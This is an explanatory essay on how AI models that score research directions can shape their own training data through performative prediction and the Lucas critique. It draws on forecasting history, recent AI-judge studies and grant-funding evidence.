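# Performative prediction and the Lucas critique when AI chooses research directions

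## How a judgment about research can change what research pays off

In machine learning, a performative prediction is one that changes the outcome it predicts. The Lucas critique is the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that relations estimated under one policy can change under another, because people adapt to the policy. Both ideas apply to AI models that score research by how likely it is to turn out well. Such a model learns from a record of which research succeeded in the past. Once its scores steer money, compute and attention, they change the record that the next version of the model learns from.

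Suppose a laboratory is considering two research directions, meaning questions or approaches to which it can assign people, money or compute. One is a method for compressing large models and the other is a method for checking mathematical proofs. An AI model reads both plans and predicts ten confirmed findings a year from compression and six from proof checking, so the laboratory gives compression most of its engineers and spare compute. A year later, compression has produced nine findings and proof checking seven. Both results go into the laboratory's database, and the next version of the model trains on them. Compression's higher count may mean it was the more promising direction, but the two may have been equally promising at the start, and the extra engineers may account for the whole difference. The database can't be used to tell which is true because it has no record of what proof checking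 would have produced with the larger team.

The loop in this invented case has four steps. It starts with a record of past research directions and their payoffs, which are measured results such as citations, benchmark gains or confirmed findings. A judge, meaning an AI model that scores research directions, ideas or papers by expected payoff, uses the record to produce scores. A selection rule, such as "fund the top tenth of proposals", uses those scores to allocate funding, compute, staff or attention. The resulting work produces payoffs, which form a new record. Retraining, which means fitting the judge again on outcomes that arose while its previous version was in use, starts the loop again.

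*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), which classifies the ways AI changes research and its evaluation, offers a sensible standard for showing that a real institution contains such a loop. A claim of causal feedback needs a traceable path from one artifact to its successor, and reuse of earlier output is not enough. For a judge of research, that means showing that the score changed where resources went, that the resources changed the payoff, and that the payoff then changed later scores. Evidence for one link, such as the effect of a grant on later output, does not establish the others.

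### Merit and feedback

A short formula separates what a direction would have yielded anyway from what its score brought about:

expected payoff = s + β × score

The merit component, s, is the part of a direction's payoff that does not depend on its score. Feedback strength, β, is how much the payoff rises when the score rises by one unit. Suppose compression and proof checking have equal merit, with s = 4 for both. The same two scores then lead to quite different records, depending on β.

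| Direction | Score | s | Payoff if β = 0.5 | Payoff if β = 0 | Payoff if β = −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 10 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Proof checking | 6 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 2.5 |

The column for β = 0.5 shows the laboratory's year. The judge forecast a gap of four findings, but the actual gap was two, and the gap in merit was zero. Anyone who compared the judge's forecasts with the results would find each forecast off by one finding and the ranking correct.

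The formula makes three simplifications. β combines how many resources each point of score brings, which depends on the selection rule, with how much payoff those resources bring, which depends on the research. The formula also treats each direction separately, but under a fixed budget, an extra point for compression takes engineers away from proof checking, so part of the recorded gap between the two can come from proof checking doing worse. Finally, the formula is linear in the score, while many selection rules have a cutoff.

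### Self-fulfilling and self-negating scores

A prediction is partly self-fulfilling when β is positive, because a high score helps bring about the high payoff it predicts, and self-negating when β is negative, because a high score lowers the payoff. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, give everyday examples of both. A platform that expects a visitor to like a video displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely. A traffic service that forecasts an empty road sends drivers onto it, which makes the road busier than forecast.

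*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) uses two starker cases from medicine as running examples. In the first, a model predicts that a patient will probably die, which can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. In the second, a model predicts that a patient will return to hospital, and this can trigger follow-up care that prevents the readmission. The first prediction is then recorded as correct and the second as an error, even though the second helped the patient. Accuracy after deployment is therefore a poor guide to whether a prediction was useful.

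An AI judge's preference for a certain kind of research proposal could be self-fulfilling. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), a study of human-AI collaboration on scientific ideas, found that AI judges can systematically favour AI-assisted proposals that human evaluators rate as comparable to the rest. If those scores determined funding and β were positive, the AI-assisted proposals would go on to build the stronger record, and a judge retrained on that record would have data to support a preference that initially had no such support. The study raises the possibility of such feedback loops, but its finding covers only the scores, which are the first step.

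A judgment about research can be self-negating only if many people act on it. Suppose many laboratories consult the same judge, and it gives its highest rating to one technique for interpreting neural networks. Forty groups take up the technique within a year. They find the same easy results, scoop one another and compete for the same few reviewers and grants, so each group gains less than it would have if only a handful had taken it up. Nobody here games the judge, just as drivers who jam a road by following a route recommendation manipulate nothing. For this reason, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) separates performative prediction from Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

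The sign of β can also change with the number of groups that join a topic. The first few groups to join a neglected topic probably help one another, while the fortieth mostly gets in the way. β could therefore be positive when one laboratory acts on a private score but negative when a whole field acts on a shared one.

Simulation offers some evidence on both self-defeating and self-fulfilling effects. In *Science Utopia?*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents play researchers who choose directions, submit papers, review one another and apply for grants, with each year's outcomes feeding into the next year's choices. When the simulation doubled the number of papers each project could submit, accepted output in worlds made up only of university researchers rose by 63 to 69 per cent. But with a fixed number of grants, the share of the original researchers still active in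 year ten fell from 39 to 24 per cent. The congestion was over money rather than a recommended topic, so this result illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure β for any direction. The simulation gave little support for the self-fulfilling effect, since narrowly winning early funding brought no significant career advantage over the following three years. The design may partly explain this. The agents submit existing papers from a real corpus, so a grant can keep a researcher active but has no obvious way to improve the research, which is the main channel for the effect in the laboratory example.

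### Forecasts that alter their outcome, 1928 to 2020

Economists and sociologists worried about this problem long before anyone trained a judge. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that economic forecasting was impossible using economic theory and statistics alone. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, he reasoned that any forecast published with enough authority would cause economic activity that would alter the outcome. He illustrated this with Sherlock Holmes and Moriarty. If Holmes plans to take the train to Dover, Moriarty will wait for him there, so Holmes should get off early. But Moriarty can foresee that too, and so on without end.

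The phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" comes from the sociologist Robert Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He defines it as an initially false account of a situation that prompts behaviour that makes it true. In his parable, set in 1932, a rumour spreads that a solvent bank is insolvent, depositors queue to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals ruin the bank. He contrasts this with predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which do not affect its orbit, so β is zero in the notation above. He also names the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", but only in a footnote.

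Merton's main subject was racial discrimination, and his examples of it are closer to research funding than his bank example is. White officials declared Black Americans unfit for higher education, denied them education funds, and then cited the small number of Black graduates as proof. White unionists excluded Black workers on the grounds that they were strikebreakers, which left many of them with little work except strikebreaking. Merton concluded that the exclusion had produced the behaviour used to justify it, because Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared where unions had admitted Black workers. He could make this comparison because some unions had changed their policy. More records from the industries that still excluded Black workers would have continued to seem like evidence for the prejudice.

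In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, treated Morgenstern's pessimism as a mathematical question and asked whether a published forecast can still be correct. If the outcome y is a function of the forecast ŷ, so that y = R(ŷ), then a public forecast is correct when ŷ = R(ŷ). If forecasts and outcomes both lie between 0 and 1 and R is continuous, at least one correct forecast must exist. This is because the graph of R is an unbroken curve from the left edge of a square to the right edge, so it must touch the diagonal where forecast and outcome are equal.

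The formula for research payoffs is a simple case of R. Setting the score equal to s + β × score gives

correct score = s / (1 − β)

With s = 4, the correct score is 8 when β = 0.5 and 3.2 when β = −0.25. At β = 1 there is no correct score, because raising the forecast by one point also raises the payoff by one point, so the payoff is always four points above the forecast. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes bounded outcomes.

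Cutoffs do more damage because they make the outcome jump at a particular score. If a laboratory staffs only directions that score at least 6, and a certain direction yields 8 findings with staff and 4 without, then scores of 8 and 4 are both correct. Two judges in separate laboratories could give the direction these different scores and both be right. If the direction instead yields 4 findings with staff and 8 without, no score is correct.

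Later writers narrowed the 1954 result without overturning it. Jordan (1980) showed in *On the predictability of economic events* that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986) still held in *Predictability and Reflexivity* that most self-defeating predictions have at least one correct version. Finding that version is the practical difficulty. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the whole function R, including how far the public will believe the forecast, and that the correct forecast differs for each degree of belief. A judge of research would need to know its own β, and therefore how closely funders follow its scores.

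Palacio-Vera's model has two kinds of people. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, as in a bank run, and "hermits" do the opposite, as when drivers avoid a road they expect to be jammed. With enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible wherever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people believe it. Among trackers, whether a public forecast comes true depends almost entirely on its credibility, and one that everyone believes can come true even without a correct private forecast behind it. Research has both kinds of people, and a judge with high standing is more worrying among trackers than among hermits.

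Machine learning researchers largely ignored this until *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought it into the theory of how models learn from data. Standard theory assumes that the data come from a fixed source, whatever the model predicts. The paper lets the source depend on the model in use, and defines performative stability as the state in which retraining returns the same model. One example, close to the formula above, is a coin whose bias depends partly on an observed feature and partly on the score the model assigns.

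The economists considered one central forecast about one aggregate, such as a price or an election result. A machine-learning model makes a separate prediction for each case, and using it can change the features of the cases as well as their outcomes, so research proposals can change along with their payoffs. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write that a deployed model can reach a low error in two ways. It can fit present conditions well, which they call learning, or it can push the data towards a state that is easier to predict, which they call steering. If a judge correctly predicts that compression research will pay off, the research may already have had merit, or the prediction may have brought in the engineers who made it succeed. The judge's error rate is the same in both cases.

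### Where the two theories meet

Performative prediction is the study of what happens when a model's outputs change its own data. The Lucas critique explains why an estimated relation breaks when the policy changes. The classic example is the Phillips curve, the historical pattern in which low unemployment went with high inflation. A government that relies on this pattern may accept more inflation to get more jobs. But firms and workers come to expect the inflation and set wages and prices accordingly, so the pattern no longer holds.

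Either effect can occur without the other. In the laboratory example, the extra engineers are enough to change the judge's data, even if no researcher changes their habits. If a funder replaced its expert panels with a lottery, researchers would probably spend less effort on each application, and an old statistical link between polished proposals and good results would weaken, even though no predictive model was involved.

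Performative prediction and the Lucas critique overlap when deploying a judge is itself the change of policy. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) explains that deploying a machine-learning model can disrupt the relation between features and outcomes, which makes historical data an unreliable guide to outcomes under the next model. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, connects this problem to Lucas's argument that a policy may invalidate the evidence behind the policymaker's model. Adding dynamics to the model does not solve the problem, since the models Lucas criticised were already dynamic. *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* (2020) restates the critique as a feedback problem, in which an economist's estimates depend on the policy rule in force.

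β has that same dependence. An analyst who measures β while a laboratory funds the top tenth of proposals has measured it for that rule. If the laboratory starts funding the top half, a point of score brings a different amount of staff, and β changes before anyone has adapted. Then people do adapt. They drop some topics and rewrite their proposals to suit the judge, and the features that used to signal a high s may stop doing so.

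*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a version of this in which both sides adapt. Authors choose between exploratory work and work designed for acceptance, while reviewers choose between careful assessment and quick proxies for quality. When reviewers rely more on proxies, authors gain more from work designed for acceptance, and as more of that work arrives, the reviewing load grows and proxies become more tempting. (The paper has its own β, which measures how strongly proxy reviewing shifts authors' incentives.) Under certain conditions, the same rules can support two stable outcomes, one with exploration and careful review and one with neither. Which one a community reaches depends on where it starts and how fast each side adjusts. The paper's numbers are illustrative inputs, so it shows that a trap like the second outcome is coherent but not whether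 any conference is in one.

Adaptation may not always be large enough to matter. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) treats how much the Lucas critique matters as an empirical question and reports conflicting answers from monetary economics. Glenn Rudebusch found in 2005 that the critique had only modest importance for models of monetary policy. Jesper Lindé had argued in 2001 that a standard test cannot detect the critique's relevance in small samples, so a reassuring result may mean very little. This problem is probably worse for AI judges of research, because there have been few changes in selection rules from which to estimate adaptation.

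## How AI systems learn to judge research directions, and how much they choose today

Developers train a judge on past research, labeling each piece with the recorded outcome that the judge learns to predict. The labels in recent work are citations, journal decisions, benchmark results, and the papers that a research community went on to publish. Attention and resources can influence some of these outcomes more easily than others, and the easier an outcome is to influence, the more easily a judge that steers attention and resources can produce evidence for its own scores.

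| Label | What attention can change | What resources can change | How a judge's score could reach the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | How many people read and cite the finished work | The quality and visibility of the work | Readers follow the judge's recommendations |
| Journal decisions | Little, since most readers arrive after the decision | The data and methods behind the article | Editors accept or reject on the score |
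| Benchmark results | Which methods people bother to test | The tuning and compute behind each method | A laboratory tunes the favoured method for longer |
| What a community published next | Which topics people take up | How many papers a topic produces | Researchers choose the topics the judge favours |

### Citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained language models to predict which of two papers has more citations, and called the trained models Scientific Judge. A model trained on raw counts would mostly learn that older papers and papers in large fields have more citations, so the team paired papers from the same subfield and a similar date. They started with 2.1 million papers posted on the preprint server arXiv up to the end of 2024. They kept a pair only if the gap between the two citation counts was at least eight and at least 30 per cent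 of the higher count. This gave 720,341 pairs, about 83 per cent of them in physics.

During training, the model reads the titles, abstracts and publication dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning and picks one. It makes eight attempts at each pair. A correct pick earns a reward of 1 and a wrong pick earns 0, and training makes the model more likely to reason as it did in its correct attempts.

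The test presents each pair to the model twice, with the order swapped, and awards a point only if the model picks the right paper both times. Random guessing would score 25 per cent. The best version, which has 30 billion parameters, scored 82.7 per cent on 1,000 pairs not used in training, up from 69.7 per cent before training. On 904 pairs of papers from 2025, after the training period, it scored 83.1 per cent. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model without this training, scored 81.6 per cent on the first set, so the gain over the best existing model was small. The test pairs also had citation gaps of at least 50 per cent of the higher count, whereas a funder choosing between two good proposals has to judge smaller differences.

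A judge could do well on such a test by recognising famous authors or fashionable topics, so the team ran two controls. The first used 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer science faculty member and came out in the same quarter and subfield. The second used 245 pairs with very similar titles and abstracts. The two main trained models beat their untrained versions by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points on these sets.

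The controls make it unlikely that the judge relies only on fame or broad topic, but they can't equalise the attention that each paper received. If one of a professor's two papers had a press release or a better-known co-author, its extra citations would still count as evidence of a better idea. Without any new training, the judge predicted which of two conference submissions had the higher review scores with 88.5 per cent accuracy. This suggests that it has learned something about quality, although the submissions in each pair were typically about six points apart on a ten-point scale. Again without new training, it predicted which of two papers drew more attention online with 86.3 per cent accuracy, which suggests that it has also learned what gets noticed.

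The rule for selecting pairs could also let a judge's scores affect its own training data. Suppose two papers of equal merit would each have collected 30 citations. The rule would exclude this pair because there is no gap. Now suppose a literature search tool ranks papers by the judge's score, and some readers shift to the higher-ranked paper, so the counts become 36 and 24. The gap is now 12 citations, a third of the higher count, so the pair enters the next training set with the paper the judge scored higher labelled as the better one.

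### Journal decisions

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) object to using citations as a label because they take years to accumulate, depend on an author's network and the journal's prestige, and are unknown when someone has to decide whether an idea is worth pursuing. Gong, Li and Zhou instead use the standing of the journal that published the work.

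With the help of field experts, the researchers sorted journals in eight social sciences into four tiers. They then reduced each article to a short pitch of its research question and theoretical framing, and asked a judge to name the tier of the journal that published it. Guessing would score 25 per cent. They fine-tuned language models, meaning they trained existing models further, on about 2,100 to 5,600 pitches per field. The best model's accuracy ranged from 55.0 per cent in public administration to 85.5 per cent in psychology. In management, where they also tested people, the best model scored 59.2 per cent on 120 pitches. A majority vote of journal editors and editorial board members scored 41.6 per cent on the 89 pitches where the vote wasn't tied.

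Attention after publication can't change which journal accepted a paper, so this label avoids the main weakness of citations. Resources can still affect the label, and the study's design makes their effect hard to detect, because the journal assessed the whole article, including data and methods that money may have paid for, while the judge is given only the question and the framing. If well-funded groups favour certain questions, the judge may rate those questions higher because of what the funding achieved.

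A model's predictions could become training labels more directly through editors' decisions, without any change in the research. Gong and colleagues propose using their models for triage. Papers with confident predictions would be quickly accepted or rejected, and human reviewers would handle the rest. The argument for this is that the most confident tenth of predictions were right 94.6 per cent of the time on average. But if a journal adopted the scheme, its fast decisions would enter the record as journal decisions, and the next AI judge would learn from them. Every confident prediction that the journal followed would count as correct, whatever the merit of the work.

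A journal couldn't easily escape this by keeping the original judge, because standards change. A model trained on management articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7 per cent on articles published after June 2025, while the same type of model trained on recent articles scored 58.3 per cent. The older model's training set was about a quarter smaller, which may explain part of the gap. The older model also put about 50 per cent too many pitches in the top tier, which the researchers attribute to rising competition for space in the best journals. Gong and colleagues conclude that such judges will need periodic retraining, and retraining closes the feedback loop.

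### Benchmark results

Of the four labels, benchmark results are the hardest for attention to change, because a method's score on a fixed test doesn't rise when more people hear of it. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) uses these results to train a judge of AI methods. Each example has a research goal and two competing methods from the same paper, and the method that wins on more benchmarks counts as the better one. The team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 such pairs and gave it a tool for finding earlier papers. On 1,585 pairs that each included a method published after June 2024, its accuracy was 77 per cent, against about 52 per cent without fine-tuning.

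Two smaller tests are closer to a real choice between projects. On 45 pairs from language processing, the system was right on 29, while a majority vote of five experts was right on 22. The second test used unpublished ideas that recruited researchers had already carried out, spending an average of 103 hours on each, so it avoids the bias of looking only at ideas good enough to publish. The system was right on 21 of these 33 pairs, or 63.6 per cent. Tossing a coin for each pair would do at least that well about one time in twelve, so this result is weak evidence.

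A method's benchmark score depends on how long its developers tuned it and how much compute they had. Wen and colleagues compare methods only within a single paper because settings and data preparation can differ between papers. This removes some of the effect of unequal resources, although authors have more reason to tune their own method than a rival's. The team also added the names of famous laboratories to the descriptions of losing methods, and the system's accuracy held up. This shows that a prestigious name in the text doesn't easily change the system's predictions, but a famous laboratory's larger budget could still have affected the results used as labels.

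*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) uses 11,488 pairs of ideas built from public leaderboards, which rank methods from many papers on one benchmark. This gives the judge a more precise target than a majority of several benchmarks, but the label also reflects differences in tuning and compute between research groups. A laboratory could raise the rank of the method the judge favoured by giving it more tuning runs, much as the extra engineers in the earlier example raised the count of findings from compression.

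Their fine-tuned model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 77.1 per cent, against 61.1 per cent for GPT-5. The training and test ideas came from similar years, so this score doesn't show how well the model judges later work. On 705 pairs from outside language processing, with results reported in 2024 or later, their models scored at most 49.1 per cent and GPT-5 scored 46.0 per cent. Random guessing would score about 25 per cent. One of their models did better on the test set from Wen and colleagues, at 67.5 per cent. A judge's accuracy in the field where it was trained therefore doesn't reliably predict its accuracy in other fields, which matters if a laboratory wants to compare directions across fields.

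### What researchers chose next

Researchers can also judge AI choices against what a research community publishes. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the literature of four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 research proposals, and compared the proposals with papers published in those areas between January and August 2026.

One part of the comparison, citation matching, measures how much a proposal's sources overlap with those of its closest human paper, and whether the proposals as a group cover the sources that the human papers used. The other part, idea matching, compares the type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan, and gives more weight to agreement on rarer features. The human level is the score that the 2026 papers get when compared with one another.

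On average, agents reached about 26 per cent of the human level on citations and 18 per cent on ideas. The human level is fairly low because papers in one area differ a lot. In the field of machine learning systems, for example, human papers scored 20.8 out of 100 on citations and 13.6 on ideas, while Claude Haiku 4.5's proposals on assigned topics scored 4.2 and 2.0. The agents found the problems people worked on much more often than the specific approaches people took, and generating up to 17 times as many proposals didn't close the gap.

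Zhong and colleagues had expert reviewers rate the ideas without knowing which came from AI. Proposals that matched no human paper received the worst ratings. This counts against the possibility that a poor match meant the agents had found good ideas that people had missed, though experts in a field may share its habits and blind spots.

This label is the easiest of the four to influence because it records which directions researchers chose, regardless of what they found. If researchers began using these models to choose projects, their papers would probably look more like the models' proposals. The models would then score higher on the benchmark even if neither the projects nor the models had improved. This could become a practical problem because Zhong and colleagues plan to keep updating the benchmark with new papers.

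In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) gave eight models the goal and results of a recent machine-learning paper and two possible next steps, one from the paper's own plans for future work and the other from a similar paper. They tested 80 such pairs, showing each in both orders. The models chose the paper's own plan both times in 45.0 to 67.5 per cent of pairs, depending on the model, and the alternative both times in 15.0 to 36.2 per cent. In the remaining pairs, their choice changed with the order.

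Trehan and Chopra don't count the alternative as a mistake, since it might be the better direction. They also reject citations and journal decisions as measures of research taste, because they say both reflect visibility, prestige and networks more than quality. An author's plan avoids some of this because later money and attention can't change what the author wrote, but that also means the plan doesn't show what eventually succeeded.

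The models often chose the same alternatives over the authors' plans. On 24 of the 80 pairs, at least four of the eight models did so consistently. Laboratories that consult models from different companies could therefore receive the same advice and crowd into the same topics, as the forty groups did in the earlier example. However, the sample is small, covering only 19 papers. People also differ from the authors. In a pilot with ten participants, 61 per cent of choices favoured the authors' plan.

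### Why later papers are not a test of a judge in use

Scientific Judge kept its accuracy on papers from 2025, and the system from Wen and colleagues did well on methods published after its training data ended. These results make it less likely that the models had memorised the answers, and they show that what the judges learned from older papers still held for later ones. But the judges weren't allocating research resources while those papers gathered their citations and results.

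When nobody acts on a score, the payoff is s, which here includes luck, an author's fame and any grant from a funder who never saw the score. A test on later papers measures how well the judge predicts s under those conditions. It doesn't provide an estimate of β or of how accurate the judge will be once people follow its scores.

Tong and colleagues define a paper's potential impact as its total expected citations, which depend on the paper and its "temporal context". Once readers or funders use Scientific Judge, its score becomes part of that context and can affect the citations it predicts. Suppose the judge picks the right paper in 83 per cent of pairs, and readers then give its picks more attention. Suppose also that this attention makes its pick the more cited paper in a third of the pairs it would otherwise have got wrong, and does not change the order in any other pair. Its measured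 accuracy would rise to about 89 per cent, but it would be no better at recognising good research.

None of the judge-training studies measures how a judge performs after its scores have directed money, staff or publication decisions. Gong and colleagues come closest to discussing this problem. They warn that a judge may inherit a bias towards dominant paradigms and against novel work, and they expect standards to keep changing. But they treat this change as independent of the judge's use, and they didn't test their triage scheme at a journal. Mule and colleagues suggest using their model to shortlist ideas, but acknowledge that they lack the experiments to say how well this would work.

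Tong and colleagues use their judge to train another model. Scientific Thinker reads a paper and proposes follow-up ideas, Scientific Judge compares the ideas, and the ones that win more comparisons earn a higher reward. After training, the larger Thinker's ideas beat those of its untrained version in 81.5 per cent of comparisons. However, three other language models made those comparisons, they also had to predict citations, and nobody carried out the ideas. The experiment therefore shows that a judge can change which research a model proposes, but it provides no outcomes from which to learn whether the new proposals were better.

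### How much AI chooses now

The leading AI companies' own accounts suggest that people still make the main choices about research. In "Research acceleration" (September 2026), OpenAI reported that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and OpenAI states that "people still set our research priorities".

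In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervise this work. The figure doesn't measure how many of Anthropic's research directions Claude chose, because leading a piece of work is different from deciding that it deserves staff and compute. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind the figure, which is another reason for caution.

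Trehan and Chopra similarly write that AI agents across the wider field are progressing rapidly at discovery where they can check their work against a clear measure, such as whether a program runs faster, but that people still choose the problems.

AI can influence these choices without having any authority to make them, as when a researcher asks a model which of two ideas to pursue and follows its answer. Trehan and Chopra asked their eight models almost exactly this question. Figures on who leads a project or sets priorities would probably not reflect this kind of influence, because the researcher would still appear as the person who decided.

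## What being funded or noticed does to a project

Economists and sociologists have used decades of grant committees' records to estimate how winning a grant affects a researcher's later work. The studies of AI judges include no such estimate. A committee may choose differently from an AI judge, but a grant of a given size probably buys the same staff and equipment whichever of them recommended it. The evidence from grants suggests that β depends heavily on which payoff is recorded. Winning one grant can greatly improve a researcher's chances of winning the next, but the measured effect on papers and citations is often small or absent.

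### Comparing winners with losers

Comparing everyone who won a grant with everyone who didn't can greatly overstate the grant's effect, because committees try to pick the stronger applicants, who would probably have won more grants later anyway. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* (Traag, Brady and colleagues, 2025) covers 109,624 applications to fourteen programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. Of the researchers who won an early-career grant, 26 per cent later won another grant from the same funder, against 15 per cent of those who were turned down. Among applicants close to the funding line, the figures were 20 and 18 per cent. Most of the 11-point gap therefore came from differences between the applicants, which belong to s, and only a small part came from the grant.

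The comparison near the line is a version of regression discontinuity, a method that estimates the effect of passing a cutoff by comparing cases just above it with cases just below. Suppose a committee scores proposals out of 100 and funds every proposal that scores at least 80. A proposal with 95 points is probably better than one with 60. Proposals with 80.5 and 79.5 points are probably about equally good, since one different reviewer could have reversed their order, yet only one of them gets the money. An analyst plots a later outcome against the score, fits a line on each side of the cutoff, and measures the vertical gap between the two lines at 80:

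effect at the cutoff = expected outcome just above − expected outcome just below

The method assumes everything else that affects the outcome changes smoothly with the score, so that only the grant jumps at the cutoff. This assumption fails if an official raises favoured applicants' scores to get them above the cutoff. Analysts can look for such problems by checking that applicants on the two sides had similar records before the competition, and that outcomes don't jump at scores away from the cutoff.

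Funders don't always follow the scores exactly. *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, a study of postdoctoral fellowships, distinguishes a sharp design, in which the funder works down the ranked list in order, from a fuzzy one, in which it funds some proposals near the funding line out of order. In the fuzzy case, the analyst divides the jump in the outcome at the line by the jump in the chance of getting a grant. If 80 per cent of applicants just above the line and 20 per cent of those just below it get a grant, and those above publish 0.6 more papers on average, the effect of a grant is 0.6 / (0.8 − 0.2), or one paper. The study warns that the method has limitations when a funder passes over several competitive proposals to fund others that better fit its priorities.

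Even a perfect design gives the effect of a grant only for proposals near the funding line, not for those every reviewer loved or those ranked at the bottom.

### Later grants

The Dutch research council scores grant applications from recent PhDs and awards €250,000 to each applicant above a cutoff. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compares the two lowest-ranked winners in each contest with the two highest-ranked losers. Of the narrow winners, 26 per cent later won the council's mid-career grant, against 10 per cent of the narrow losers. Over eight years, the winners collected more than twice as much in later grants as the losers, a difference of about €180,000. By 2018, 28 per cent of the winners were full professors, against 19 per cent of the losers.

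Superior ability is an unlikely explanation. If the winners had been better, mid-career success should have risen steadily from rank to rank, but no other pair of neighbouring ranks differed significantly. Robert Merton named this pattern the Matthew effect in 1968, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who already have receive more. In science, it means a researcher who has succeeded once is more likely to succeed again than an equally able researcher who hasn't.

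Part of the Dutch effect came from losers' decisions not to apply again. Only 40 per cent of them applied for the mid-career grant, against 59 per cent of winners, and Bol and colleagues found that this wasn't because losers had left academia or the country. These percentages imply that about 44 per cent of the winners who applied got the grant, compared with 25 per cent of the losers who applied. If losers had applied as often as winners and kept the same success rate, about 15 per cent of them would have won, closing roughly 5 points of the 16-point gap. The rest could reflect reviewers' respect for a previous award, or the time the first grant gave winners to prepare a better proposal.

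The larger study by Traag and colleagues found a much smaller effect, of about three percentage points near the funding line, with a roughly 9 per cent probability that the true effect was zero or negative. The results also varied between funders. At Luxembourg's national fund, 46 per cent of narrow winners won a later grant, against 14 per cent of narrow losers. At the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, 38 per cent of narrow winners did, against 50 per cent of narrow losers. The estimates for most single funders were too uncertain to support firm conclusions, but some of the variation may arise because the Luxembourg fund encourages follow-up applications, while the Canadian one offers bridge grants to strong applicants who narrowly missed.

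Traag and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all the applicants, including those far from the line. For an applicant of average quality, the chance of applying again within five years was 36 per cent after a win and 29 per cent after a loss. Reviewers did not score previous winners higher, and may have scored them slightly lower. On this evidence, the Matthew effect in funding arises mainly because winners are more likely to apply again. A judge trained on later grants would then partly learn who had been encouraged to keep applying, and it would count a researcher who stopped applying as one whose direction had failed.

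These studies measure the jump in later success at a cutoff, whereas β is the change in later success per point of score. β equals the effect of the grant multiplied by how much one more point raises the chance of getting it. If an extra point raises that chance by 5 percentage points, and a grant raises the chance of later funding by 16 percentage points, as in the Dutch study, β is 0.8 percentage points per point of score.

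### Papers, citations and private investment

Bol and colleagues found that the same Dutch grants produced no jump at the cutoff in publications, citations, or the h-index, which combines the two. So for the same people, scored by the same committee, β is large if the outcome is later funding and close to zero if it is citations.

Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, studied all applications for standard research grants at the US National Institutes of Health from 1980 to 2000. Winning a grant of about $1.7 million raised a researcher's output over the following five years by only one paper, or 7 per cent.

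Applicants who lose can find money elsewhere, so Jacob and Lefgren's result does not mean that a paper costs $1.7 million. They consider it consistent with a competitive market in research funding. Suppose a laboratory publishes 15 papers in five years with a large grant and 5 without one. If nine in ten losers get an equal grant from another funder, the losers will average 14 papers. The measured effect of winning is then one paper, or 7 per cent, even though the effect of having the money is ten papers.

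A judge's influence could be close to either figure, depending on how many funders follow it. If only one funder uses the judge, β stays small because a rejected laboratory can apply elsewhere. When all funders use it, the laboratory has nowhere else to apply, and the effect of the score approaches the full ten papers. Estimates based on many independent committees could therefore greatly understate the feedback from a shared judge.

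However, losers' other grants may not explain every weak result. Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, studied 814 researchers who reached the final round of early-career competitions at the UK's Medical Research Council between 2006 and 2016. They excluded 45 losers who had won an early-career award from another funder. They estimated each applicant's chance of success from characteristics such as age, institution and earlier publications, then used these estimates to weight the applicants so that winners and losers matched on those characteristics, rather than comparing people near a cutoff. Winners later received significantly more research income, but their publications and citations did not differ significantly overall from those of losers.

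Weighting can't remove differences that the data don't record, such as how convincing the panel found a proposal. These differences would usually favor the winners, so the winners' higher income is weaker evidence that the award caused it, but the lack of an effect on papers is harder to dismiss. The average also hides the fact that women who won were cited more than women who lost, while there was no significant difference among men. In interviews with award holders, women stressed the protected time that came with the award, and some had received mentoring or leadership training designed for women, so the award may have given them more than money.

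Small companies seem to respond much more strongly. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) used the rankings of applicants for the US Department of Energy's small-business grants. A first grant of $150,000 raised a firm's chance of attracting venture capital from about 10 to 19 per cent, and more than two-thirds of the effect appeared within two years. Patents and revenue also rose. The effect was stronger for firms with less access to other finance.

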